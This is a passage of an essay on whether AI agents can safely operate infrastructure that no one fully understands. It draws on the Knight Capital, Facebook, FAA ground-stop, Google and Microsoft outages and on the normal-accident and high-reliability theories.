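# Whether AI systems can safely run infrastructure that no single person understands

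## What it means that nobody understands the whole system

Large computer infrastructure includes the networks that carry internet traffic, the systems that log people into their accounts, and the cloud services on which other companies run their software. Many engineers build and repair these systems, and each knows only a part. Automatic programs already do much of the routine work, such as starting and stopping machines, shifting load and installing updates. Companies have begun to give some of the remaining work to AI agents. These are language models that use tools and take several steps towards a goal, such as finding out why a website has slowed down and repairing it.

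Whether agents can run such infrastructure safely depends on both the agents and the systems they would operate. Most of the large outages so far did not involve AI, but they show what any operator of these systems, human or machine, must handle.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in its trading software. The firm then accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that closed an investigation by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

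The software at fault was SMARS, a program on eight servers that received customers' "parent" orders and sent each one to the exchanges as one or more "child" orders. SMARS still contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. It didn't retest Power Peg afterwards, so nobody found out that the function would no longer stop sending child orders if it were called again.

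This was a latent defect, a fault that does no harm until particular conditions occur together, which in this case took seven years. In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS to take part. The new code reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. This was harmless as long as the new code replaced the old code on every server. From 27 July Knight's technicians copied the new code onto a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight.

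When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders with nothing to stop it. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

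Its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, presumably because they thought the latest change had caused the trouble. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started running on those servers too.

People or systems at Knight already had much of the information that could have stopped this. Whoever moved the counter in 2005 presumably knew about the move. The people who wrote the new code knew what the flag now meant, and they expected Power Peg to be gone. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Another part of the order system registered that the parent orders were complete,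 but that information never reached SMARS. Senior staff watched an enormous position build up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not display limits, ran late under heavy load and could not halt trading. The account also collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from.

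Knight had no complete written description of its trading systems and controls either. Its compliance department had spent most of a year on one, but until July 2012 the document left out an entire trading desk, which had made erroneous trades in the preceding months.

The SEC concluded that ordinary precautions would have been enough. A second technician could have checked the servers, someone could have monitored the e-mails, and a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. It also faulted Knight for giving its engineers no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to exchanges.

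### The basic parts

Production is the live system that real users depend on, as opposed to a test copy. It is nearly always a distributed system, meaning many computers that work together over a network. Each computer has only partial and slightly outdated information about the others, because messages take time and some get lost. Knight's eight servers formed a small distributed system.

Large services separate the machines that carry users' traffic from the control plane, the part that configures and directs them. An engineer can change ten thousand machines by changing one instruction in the control plane, which then distributes it. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also allows one wrong instruction to reach every machine.

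Users reach a service through two further systems. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the network address of a machine. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses traffic can reach through them. A company whose machines all work can still disappear from the internet if its DNS entry is wrong or its network stops announcing its addresses.

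Permissions are the actions that a user, program or agent may take, such as reading a log, restarting a server or deleting a database. They depend on authentication, which verifies the identity of a user or program.

Failover automatically moves work from a failed or overloaded part to a spare. This helps as long as the spare can handle the extra load. Otherwise the spare can fail too, and then the next one, which engineers call a cascading failure.

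A staged rollout releases a change to a small share of machines first, and to more only if nothing goes wrong. Knight put its new code on a few servers at a time, but the stock exchange's programme didn't open until 1 August, so the early stages had presumably handled none of the orders that would have exposed the fault. A rollback returns a system to the state it had before a change. Knight's attempt failed because it restored the old code on the seven servers, but the incoming orders were still of the new kind.

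### Partial models, repaired during incidents

In March 2017 about twenty engineers and researchers from IBM, Ohio State University, the online marketplace Etsy and the stock exchange IEX met in New York to go through three near-outages in detail. They called their group the SNAFUcatchers, and a winter storm named Stella kept many of them in the city for an extra night. *Winter storm STELLA*, the group's report, prepared under David Woods of Ohio State, begins by observing that engineers never see or touch running software. They see text and graphs that represent it, type commands, and infer the rest from a mental model, a private idea of which parts exist and how they affect each other.

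These models differ between colleagues, have gaps, and go out of date as other people change the system. Woods states as a theorem that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any single agent's model of it falls rapidly, though this is a generalisation from experience and has not been proved.

One of the three cases began when the installation of a single test server failed because of an incompatible version of Apache, the program that delivers web pages. Somebody changed the installation recipe to force the newest version. An automatic updater that ran every ten minutes picked up the change and began installing the new version on several hundred production servers, where it would not start. The engineers had believed that installing one server could not affect the others. The site kept running, with difficulty, on a handful of machines that still had the old version because their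 updaters were broken. Recovery took several hours and was harder because some of the monitoring tools also ran on Apache.

The SNAFUcatchers call that last kind of dependency, where a part needs the function it supplies in order to work, a "strange loop". They found such loops in all three cases. In another of the cases, even the simplest command on a struggling server took minutes because an audit program logged every command before letting it run, and the logging system had jammed.

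The engineers got out of these situations by correcting their picture of the system as they went. They started from fragments, formed a guess, tested it and dropped it. SNAFUcatchers quote the view that "our skill is in being able to update our model efficiently and appropriately". One weakness in the evidence is that the firms chose the three cases themselves, and their staff had brought all three under control. The cases show how repair works when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds.

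Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, had reached a similar view by studying patient safety. *How Complex Systems Fail*, his 1998 list of eighteen short propositions, argues that complex systems always contain several faults at once. Removing all of them would cost too much, and it is hard to tell before an accident which ones will matter. The systems keep running because they have spare capacity and people work around the faults. Because a catastrophe requires several small faults to combine, Cook thinks it is a mistake to look for a single "root cause". He also describes every action by an operator as a gamble, which outsiders recognise as one only when it goes wrong. Engineers who run websites took the paper as a description of their own work. One of them called it required reading for the industry in a post about web operations on the blog Kitchen Soap, also titled *How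 Complex Systems Fail*.

The SNAFUcatchers list Knight as an example of "dark debt", their term for a weakness that lies in the interaction between parts and that nobody can recognise until an incident reveals it. Knight is an imperfect example, because the SEC found that a simple double-check would have prevented the disaster. Anyone who compared the files on the eight servers would have seen the mismatch, but it looked trivial by itself. To see that it could cost $460 million, the same person would have had to know about the reused flag and the counter that somebody had moved seven years earlier.

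A safeguard added after an accident may prevent only that same accident. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks kept using test data from a weekend drill after real trading had resumed. The firm added checks for that system and that data, and the SEC criticised it for guarding only against an exact repetition. Cook argues that an identical accident is already very unlikely, because the mixture of faults keeps changing, and that such remedies usually add parts and connections that can fail in new combinations. He thinks operators need regular contact with failure to learn where a system's limits lie, a concern the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised about automation in 1983.

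### Perrow's two conditions

Cook's propositions do not explain why some systems seem much more prone to these combinations than others. The sociologist Charles Perrow had offered an explanation in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of his analysis of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argues there, and in a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, that a certain type of accident is inevitable in systems that meet two conditions.

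The first is complex interactions, in which parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot directly observe. For example, two subsystems may share a component, or one process may use waste heat from another. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

The second condition is tight coupling, which means the parts are so closely linked that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. The process cannot wait, there is only one way to do it, and there is little slack. A dam is tightly coupled, but its interactions are linear, so people can understand what has broken even if they cannot fix it in time. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher and the administration can delay a bad decision. Nuclear plants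 meet both conditions, and on the SEC's facts, SMARS did too. A flag connected two unrelated functions, and SMARS sent out millions of orders while people were still reading their screens.

Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Their instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by doing what their training prescribed. More than half of the reactor core melted. All of it might have melted if someone had not arrived about two hours into the accident and seen the situation afresh.

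Perrow argued that a tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is no time to confer and only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole. But if its parts also interact in complex ways, it needs local control too, because only the people closest to an odd combination of small faults can make sense of it. He saw no way to resolve this conflict short of an expensive redesign. Copies of one AI agent could work next to every component and exchange what they find within seconds. This is part of the appeal of AI agents, because it might seem to resolve the conflict, but in a distributed system their shared picture would also be partial and slightly out of date.

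Adding safeguards does not guarantee safety either. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that warnings and backups add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

The theory applies less widely than its reputation suggests. Perrow did not count Chernobyl, Bhopal, the *Challenger* space shuttle or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as normal accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in each. In a pure normal accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong. The Knight case probably wouldn't qualify either, given how many missing controls the SEC found. Perrow also conceded that the year 2000 date change had gone better than his theory might have led people to fear. Many computers failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and he took this as a sign that the world as a whole is less tightly coupled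 than many had thought.

### The high-reliability reply, and Sagan's test

A group of researchers at Berkeley thought Perrow had overlooked the organisations that do not fail. They granted that the pessimistic view seemed, as Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts put it, "as well grounded in experience as in theory", but they looked for exceptions and found their best-known one on the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers. The trio's 1987 paper, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describes flight operations at sea as the most extreme activity their group had studied, with the least stable surroundings and the greatest tension between safety and efficiency.

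Aircraft carriers are a good comparison for computer infrastructure because nobody fully understands them either. Rochlin and colleagues point out that no one, on or off the ship, can know the content and order of every task that safe flying requires. The crew divides the work among small groups and coordinates them. Members of the high-reliability school hold that such organisations can run hazardous systems safely for decades. A blog essay, *High reliability organizations* (2019), lists the features they credit for this, which include several independent channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a danger, constant training, study of near misses and rehearsal of imagined failures.

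Critics question how widely the result applies. The editors' opening chapter of *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original studies looked at subunits, which need not represent the larger organisation. Flight operations, for example, are only one of a carrier's tasks, alongside navigation, weapons handling and supply. The engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Frequent change makes the result harder to apply to computer infrastructure. Rochlin and colleagues attribute the carriers' way of working as much to history and continuity as to design, but one website that the SNAFUcatchers describe changed as often as twenty times a day. Its engineers cannot rely on memory as much as a crew that has practised the same launch for years.

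In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the predictions of the two theories against the record of American nuclear weapons, including the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning organisation NORAD and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland. This case looked favourable to the high-reliability school because the armed forces had money, discipline and intensive training, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred.

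The details were less reassuring. Sagan recounts how an unstable pilot deliberately turned on both arming switches for the nuclear bombs on his aircraft, and how false warnings during the Cuban crisis led pilots and radar operators to believe that an attack on the United States had begun. Internal politics and cover-ups limited what the services learned from such incidents. Sagan judged that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. Perrow agreed, though he had a stake in the theory. In *Accidents, Normal* he credits Sagan with adding that groups inside an organisation have interests that can override safety, and that backup systems may do more harm than good.

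A defender of the high-reliability school can reply that none of these incidents led to a nuclear war, so the defences held. Near misses can support either theory, because each involves both a failure and a recovery. Sagan's cases are stronger evidence that a system can have a clean accident record without being under its operators' control.

### What "safely" has to mean

Neither side of this dispute assumes that anyone understands the whole system. They disagree about whether an organisation can be safe when nobody does. For AI, we can therefore ask whether failures become more frequent, larger or harder to undo when an agent takes over part of a human team's work in operating such a system.

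Requiring an AI agent to understand the entire system before it touches production sets a standard that no engineer meets. Human teams also sometimes make things worse, as Knight's did when it removed the working code. But members of a team understand the system in different ways, so one may notice what another misses. At Three Mile Island, a newcomer saw what the others had missed. Ten copies of one AI agent might all have the same gap in their understanding. Counting successful repairs is also not enough to judge safety, because an agent that fixes more incidents than people do could still be less safe if its occasional errors spread further.

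Much depends on how much freedom the agent has. At the lowest of three degrees, the agent only advises. It reads logs and measurements and proposes a diagnosis, and people take every action. An agent advising Knight might have connected the 97 e-mails with the eighth server before the market opened. At the middle degree, the agent prepares a specific action, such as shutting down SMARS, and carries it out once a person approves. At the highest degree, it acts alone within its permissions, and people learn of the action afterwards. A company can use different degrees for different actions, such as letting an agent restart a server alone but requiring approval before it changes the control plane.

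Approval takes time. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, so spending five minutes reaching the right person and explaining the proposal would have cost around $50 million. Approval also depends on how well the approver understands the action, and the people available to approve a repair that morning were the ones who took the new code off seven working servers.

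## Two network failures: Facebook in 2021 and US air traffic control in 2026

Knight's engineers misread their system, but they could still access and change it. Facebook's engineers lost that ability on 4 October 2021, when a routine maintenance job disconnected the company's data centres and broke many of the tools for repairing them. On 13 November 2026, a technician replacing one device in Arkansas set off a failure that stopped flight departures across the United States.

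### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private network that the company calls its backbone. It consists of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable, plus routers that direct each piece of traffic to its next stop. Large data centres store the data and do the heavy computing, while smaller facilities connect the backbone to the public internet. When somebody opens the app, their phone contacts the nearest small facility, which fetches messages and pictures from a large data centre over the backbone. *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021), posted the day after the outage, describes this network and how it failed.

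Engineers regularly take part of the backbone out of service to repair a cable, add capacity or update a router. During one of these jobs, a command meant only to assess the available capacity shut down every connection in the backbone. In its post about the outage, Facebook did not say whether an engineer or a program issued the command. The company had a tool to audit such commands and block dangerous ones, but a bug let this one through. Outsiders know little more about the command or the tool. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the tool, Facebook replied that it had nothing to add to its post.

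The small facilities also answered DNS queries, and their DNS servers announced their own addresses to other networks over BGP. Facebook had programmed the servers to withdraw those announcements whenever they lost contact with the data centres, because losing contact normally meant a bad network connection. This is sensible when one facility has a fault, because queries then go to a healthy one. On 4 October all the facilities lost contact at once, so all their DNS servers withdrew their announcements. The servers were still running, but the rest of the internet had no route to them.

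The command had an effect that nobody intended and the audit tool had a bug, but the DNS servers' withdrawal worked as Facebook had designed it. The design made sense only if another site was still working, which a server cannot determine by checking its own connection. Facebook's apps would have failed even without the withdrawal, because nothing could reach the data centres. But the withdrawal also made DNS unavailable, and many of the engineers' tools needed it.

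From outside, the outage looked like a DNS fault, and a Facebook employee said so to NBC News while it was happening (reprinted in CircleID, 2021). Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* explains that failing DNS was only the first symptom, and compares the effect to someone pulling the cables out of the data centres all at once. ThousandEyes, a firm that measures networks, found that the apps were unavailable for more than seven hours, and took this as a sign that more than DNS had broken.

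Meanwhile, billions of devices kept requesting the missing addresses, which slowed networks unrelated to Facebook. Krebs on Security (2021) quotes Bill Woodcock of the Packet Clearing House, an organisation that helps run internet infrastructure, who saw stray DNS traffic rise by 40 per cent worldwide.

### Repair tools that depend on the system they repair

Facebook's engineers normally reached the data centres over the network that had just gone down. The company's out-of-band access, a separate connection kept for emergencies, was down too, and Facebook did not explain why. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools for investigating outages. The employee who spoke to NBC could not open tools supplied by other companies either, and said that "everyone is just sort of standing around".

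Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres in person. The company had designed the buildings to be hard to enter and the routers inside to be hard to modify, even with physical access, to keep intruders out. It took extra time to activate the procedures that would let the engineers in and allow them to work on the servers. After that, they could confirm the cause and restore the backbone. Facebook considered the better day-to-day security worth the delay.

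The SNAFUcatchers' "strange loops" had the same form, but the engineers in those cases could still work on the machines remotely, though slowly. Such loops are easy to create without noticing. A team that builds a repair tool will usually run it on the company's network and give it a name in the company's DNS, as it would any other program. The tool then works in other emergencies but fails in one that affects the network or DNS.

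Restarting was also risky. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have endangered everything from the electrical systems to the caches, which hold frequently used data to reduce demand on the databases. The engineers raised the load gradually, helped by their experience of "storm" drills, in which Facebook deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The services came back without another large failure. But Facebook had never run a drill that took down the entire backbone. Such a drill might have revealed that the repair tools and the emergency access would go down too.

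An AI agent would probably have been no better able to fix the outage than the engineers were. If it ran on Facebook's machines or worked through Facebook's internal tools, it would have lost access to them when the engineers did. An agent on another company's computers would have kept running, but it would still have needed a way into Facebook's network, and it couldn't have gone to a data centre in person.

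A company could give its agent a separate access route that works without the main network or DNS. It would have to defend that route against intruders and limit what the agent could do through it. Facebook had put security ahead of emergency access when it made its buildings and routers so hard to get into. The company would also have to test the route by cutting the main network, because Facebook's own emergency access did not work in 2021.

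### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

Facebook owned the backbone, the audit tool and the DNS servers, while several organisations share the equivalent work in American air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs the aircraft, but the defence contractor L3Harris owns and operates the network connecting the FAA's facilities. Among other things, this network carries controllers' voices to the antennas that reach the aircraft and brings back the pilots' replies, according to a CNN report on the website of KSL, a Utah broadcaster.

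L3Harris was moving this network from copper lines to fibre. It was also replacing routers that dated from 2001 and were due for replacement in 2006, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding*. The new routers came from Juniper Networks, part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE).

On 1 December, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee how he thought the failure began (FedScoop, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a new device at El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, and had trouble again when he returned on Friday 13 November. By Bedford's account, the main fibre line had a fault that the technician did not know about, which prevented the device from configuring itself properly. The technician forced the installation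 through. This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, and the signals spread across the network.

Around 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radio and radar signals became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. The FAA measured 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a radar installation at Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) takes these details from the FAA's own account. A rate of 200 to 250 attempts a second would be minor for a modern network, as Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* points out, but the FAA's older equipment could not cope with it.

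Departures stopped at 3:54 p.m. and resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. All aircraft already in the air landed safely. Controllers never lost contact completely because some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that critical life-saving, police and military flights continued.

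The government stopped departures without knowing what was wrong. The City Weekly's *'Root cause' of nationwide ground stop is unknown, FAA says* quotes Bedford telling reporters the next day, "We couldn't explain the instability." He said the FAA was unwilling to risk the problem spreading to the point where a sensor lost its connection with aircraft. Knight had kept trading while its engineers looked for the fault, but the FAA had a fallback that required no diagnosis, because aircraft that have not taken off are safe on the ground. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reports Bedford's testimony that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy made the decision knowing the burden it would place on travellers and airlines.

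Published counts of the affected flights measure different things. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on 13 November, 9,082 of them by major airlines, and cautioned that the ground stop had not directly caused all of them. Reuters reported more than 18,000 cancellations over three days and more than 1.5 million affected passengers, in a story The Straits Times ran as *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. An earlier Reuters story, which The Straits Times ran as *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, used the same number for "disrupted" flights, so the 18,000 may include some delays. The *Dallas Morning News*, in an article reprinted by AviationPros, wrote that about 3,500 flights were grounded, presumably those waiting to leave while the stop was in force.

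### Why the source was hard to find

The first sign was that staff at Indianapolis Center, which covers parts of Indiana, Ohio, Kentucky and West Virginia, had trouble talking to flight crews. According to Tom's Hardware, the FAA searched the whole country before it found the two sites. The signals came and went, and the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that controllers had trouble with their backup lines as well as their primary ones. Controllers therefore could not avoid the problem or narrow it down by changing lines.

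The device in Amarillo made the search harder because L3Harris had replaced it about three weeks earlier. According to Duffy, it started flooding the network when the technician switched on the new device in Arkansas. An engineer who looked for the most recent change, as Knight's engineers presumably did, would have found only one of the two sources.

The new model's record gave little reason to suspect it. The FAA said it had tested the device for a year, and the first 68 installations worked, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*. L3Harris pointed to a much longer record of similar upgrades at thousands of sites, but that record covers the move from copper to fibre in general, so it is weak evidence of how this device would behave on a bad line.

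Fewer than 2 per cent of the more than 3,600 planned Juniper devices were in service. This was in effect a staged rollout, and it failed to contain the damage. Staged rollouts work well if a faulty machine mainly harms its own users. Here each new device could send messages across the shared network, and two were enough to disturb 17 centres. Knight had a similar problem when one faulty server out of eight could trade without limit.

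Officials had also misjudged the site. Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that his department had considered El Dorado a remote site where the work would have little or no effect on national airspace, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. The FAA generally maintains its major facilities at night and remote sites by day, so the technician was working on a busy Friday afternoon.

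Each party had different information about the failure. The technician knew that the October attempt had failed and that he was having trouble again. FAA staff saw unstable radio and radar, but Bedford testified that they knew only that the system was overloaded. L3Harris held the network's logs and knew where its people were working, but Duffy said its monitoring equipment was wholly insufficient and criticised the company for taking too long to locate the source. HPE knew how the device was supposed to work, but L3Harris had configured it and connected it to the older equipment.

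### Competing explanations

On 30 November L3Harris announced that it had found an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit had made worse. It said the incompatibility had set off the flood and that it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. The company did not name the two types. It also did not explain why one unit caused so much trouble when 68 of the same model were already running, as WPXI's *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) notes.

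HPE had already denied that its device malfunctioned, saying that, based on what it knew, the device had worked as the installer had configured it. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, added that the device was a "circuit to packet" platform, not a router. Such platforms let older equipment built for dedicated lines send its data over a modern network. HPE and L3Harris could both be right, because two devices can each follow their settings and still flood a network when connected.

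Bedford's House testimony focused instead on a "bad installation" over a faulty fibre line, though he also acknowledged a design flaw that the FAA had taken steps to fix. Duffy told the Senate a day later that L3Harris had configured and placed the device in a way that made messages circulate repeatedly. He called this the vendor's error and said the device itself was sound. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports both testimonies. The accounts overlap, but a faulty cable, a wrong setting and incompatible products need different repairs.

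The FAA had not confirmed L3Harris's finding by 2 December. It declined to comment when the company published the finding, and CNN reported shortly before the hearings that the agency had not independently verified it. The analysis Bedford presented was preliminary and still under evaluation.

Duffy's account of the technician should also be read with some caution, because he told reporters that the FAA had been unable to interview the man. He complained that L3Harris would not hand over its logs of the failed installation and that he could not get them because the company owned them. L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access and that officials had been reading the logs at its headquarters since 14 November. Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate both the contractor and the FAA's supervision of it.

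Everyone who offered an explanation had something to gain from it. L3Harris and HPE each had a product or a contract to protect, and Duffy was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. The cause remains uncertain, though an outside investigator with access to the logs and the devices could probably settle much of the dispute.

The FAA dealt with the immediate danger by switching off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices and stopping new installations. Duffy promised that "this particular incident will not happen again", which is probably true. But like the remedies Cook criticised, the promise does not cover the next unexpected combination of old and new equipment.

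Some people suspected AI because the FAA had extended a system called SMART to all 22 en route centres three days before the ground stop. SMART combines data on weather, flight paths and staffing and recommends adjustments to people, who make the decisions. The FAA and the company that designed SMART both said it was not the cause, as Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop* reports. Their denials do not rule out AI elsewhere in the network, but none of the explanations from Bedford, Duffy, L3Harris or HPE involves AI. The suspicion still fed a public debate about AI and that week's outages, including one at Microsoft 365.

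### What an operator would have had to know

To prevent the Facebook outage, an operator would have needed to know that the command could disconnect the backbone and that the audit tool would not stop it. To predict how long the repair would take, the operator would also have needed to know that all the DNS servers would withdraw their routes together and that the repair tools and emergency access would fail too.

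Much of this information already existed inside Facebook. Somebody had written the withdrawal rule on purpose, and the people who built the repair tools could have found out that they needed DNS. Apparently nobody had put these facts together, and no drill had forced anyone to. The bug was in the audit tool's code, but presumably nobody had noticed it. Someone who read all of Facebook's code and settings could in principle have worked out most of the sequence in advance. An AI agent might do this better than a person, because no engineer has time to read everything.

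Reading would have helped much less in the FAA's case. An operator would have had to know that the fibre line at El Dorado had a fault, that a device having trouble configuring itself over that line would flood the network, that a second device in Texas would add to the flood, and that a few hundred connection attempts a second would be too many for the old equipment. By Bedford's account, the technician did not know about the fault in the line. L3Harris said it had found the incompatibility only after the failure, despite years of analysis and testing. If that is right, probably no document described it for an agent to read. To find it beforehand, someone would have had to connect the old and new equipment on a test network, damage the line between them and watch what happened.

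Two earlier failures were more general warnings. Hanson recalls that the Transportation Department's inspector general traced a 2009 outage, which delayed 820 flights, to a router that a technician had misconfigured. The technician worked for Harris, which later became part of L3Harris. In September 2025 a communications failure grounded flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours, and the FAA said L3Harris had failed to ensure the backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. Both cases were good reasons to doubt that a router at a remote site was harmless, or that a backup line would contain the damage, though neither pointed specifically to a flood of messages from Arkansas.

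If Bedford's account is right, an operator could also have avoided the ground stop with much less knowledge. The October installation had failed, and the fault in the line was still there when the technician returned. If a rule had required him to stop and call for help when the second attempt also ran into trouble, the device would have stayed off the network, even though nobody yet knew why it would not install. L3Harris's finding does not settle whether a smooth installation would have caused a flood later. An equivalent rule for an AI agent doing the same job would limit repeated attempts and forbid the agent to override an error. The people in charge could set both limits without knowing anything about the cable.

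## Authentication failures at Google and Microsoft

At Facebook and the FAA, machines lost contact with each other. A failed login system can lock people out even when every machine and cable works, because a service has to refuse requests when it cannot verify who sent them. Google's login system failed for about 50 minutes on 14 December 2020. Microsoft's failed on 15 March 2021, with the main failure lasting about two hours. In 2023, Microsoft's systems accepted forged logins because the company had left an old key in use.

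### How tokens and signing keys work

A large company usually has an identity service that checks passwords for many of its products. When a user logs in, the service issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user and includes an expiry time. The user's browser or app sends the token with later requests, so the user doesn't have to type the password each time.

The identity service signs each token with a private key, a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but only a holder of the private key can produce one. If somebody alters the token, the signature no longer matches. The identity service publishes a list of its public keys, which other services download and store. A mail server can then check a token without contacting the identity service.

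Many tokens are "bearer" tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. Someone who steals one can act as the token's user until it expires, while someone who steals the private key can create new tokens for every account the key covers. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents, compares these keys to crown jewels in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

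Companies periodically replace their signing keys, which engineers call rotation, so that a stolen key works only for a limited time. The new public key has to be on the list before the identity service starts signing with the matching private key, and the old public key has to stay there until the last token signed with its private key has expired. Services reject valid tokens if the company removes the old public key too early, but if the company never removes it, anyone who has copied the matching private key can keep forging tokens.

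Nearly every other service depends on authentication, because any service that holds private data or charges for its use must check who is making each request. Programs also authenticate themselves to each other, so a failure can stop automated work too. In March 2020, errors in the system that controls what each user of Google's cloud may do disrupted many services for three and a half hours. Google Cloud (2020) explained that its commitment to privacy and security made this system "a common dependency".

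### Google, 14 December 2020

Google's User ID Service keeps an identifier for every Google account and handles the credentials that keep people logged in. Its data is stored in a database spread over many computers, which coordinate changes through a protocol called Paxos. One computer acts as leader and writes each update. For security, the service rejects a request if it detects that the data it is reading is out of date. If it used outdated data, it might, for example, still accept a password that the owner had changed after a theft.

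A separate automatic system set each service's quota, the amount of storage it was allowed. In October 2020, while moving the User ID Service to a new quota system, Google left parts of the old one in place, and these wrongly reported the service's usage as zero. A grace period delayed enforcement. When it ended, the automation cut the service's quota, according to Google's incident report, which SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* quotes at length.

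The cut stopped the leader from writing to the account database. The existing records remained, but most reads soon returned outdated data, and the service rejected them, as Google had designed it to. SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) reports that every Google Workspace app that needed a login was down, including Gmail and Google Docs.

Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover a single service reporting zero load. Google did not explain why. One plausible reason is that zero is the correct figure for a service that has been shut down, and quota systems are partly meant to reclaim unused storage. A check would have needed a second figure, such as the number of logins the service was handling, to recognise this zero as a mistake. An engineer who saw zero load reported for Google's identity service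 would probably have doubted the measurement. The grace period left possibly two months for somebody to look, but apparently nobody did.

Google repaired the fault quickly. GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020) includes Google's timeline, in which the quota fell at 11:43 UTC and engineers had found the cause and a possible fix by 12:08. They switched off quota enforcement in one data centre at 12:22 and in all of them five minutes later. Error rates were normal by 12:33. It helped that the trouble started as soon as the new quotas took effect, and that the engineers only had to disable a rule.

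They were also lucky that they could still reach the quota system, because the failure affected some of Google's own tools. In a preliminary statement, reproduced in IsDown's *Google Cloud Infrastructure Components Incident #20013* (2020), Google blamed errors in its internal tools for delays in telling the public. Nearly all programs running on Google's cloud could not send measurements to its monitoring service. GitLab, which hosts software projects and relied on that cloud, could not report the problem because Google's ticket system required a login. GitLab concluded that it needed a way to contact Google that did not run on Google's services.

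### Microsoft, 15 March 2021

Azure Active Directory, since renamed Entra, is Microsoft's identity service for companies and other organisations. In 2021, an automated program removed its signing keys on a schedule once they were no longer in use. One key had been marked "retain" for several weeks because a complicated migration between clouds still needed it, but a bug made the program ignore the mark and remove the key. Microsoft gave this explanation in a preliminary analysis soon afterwards.

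Microsoft noted that the key had been marked "retain" for longer than normal, and that this exposed the bug. Presumably earlier keys had lost the mark before their scheduled removal, so it had never mattered whether the program read it. This is another latent defect, and it is misleading because an engineer checking whether the key was safe would have seen the mark and concluded that it was.

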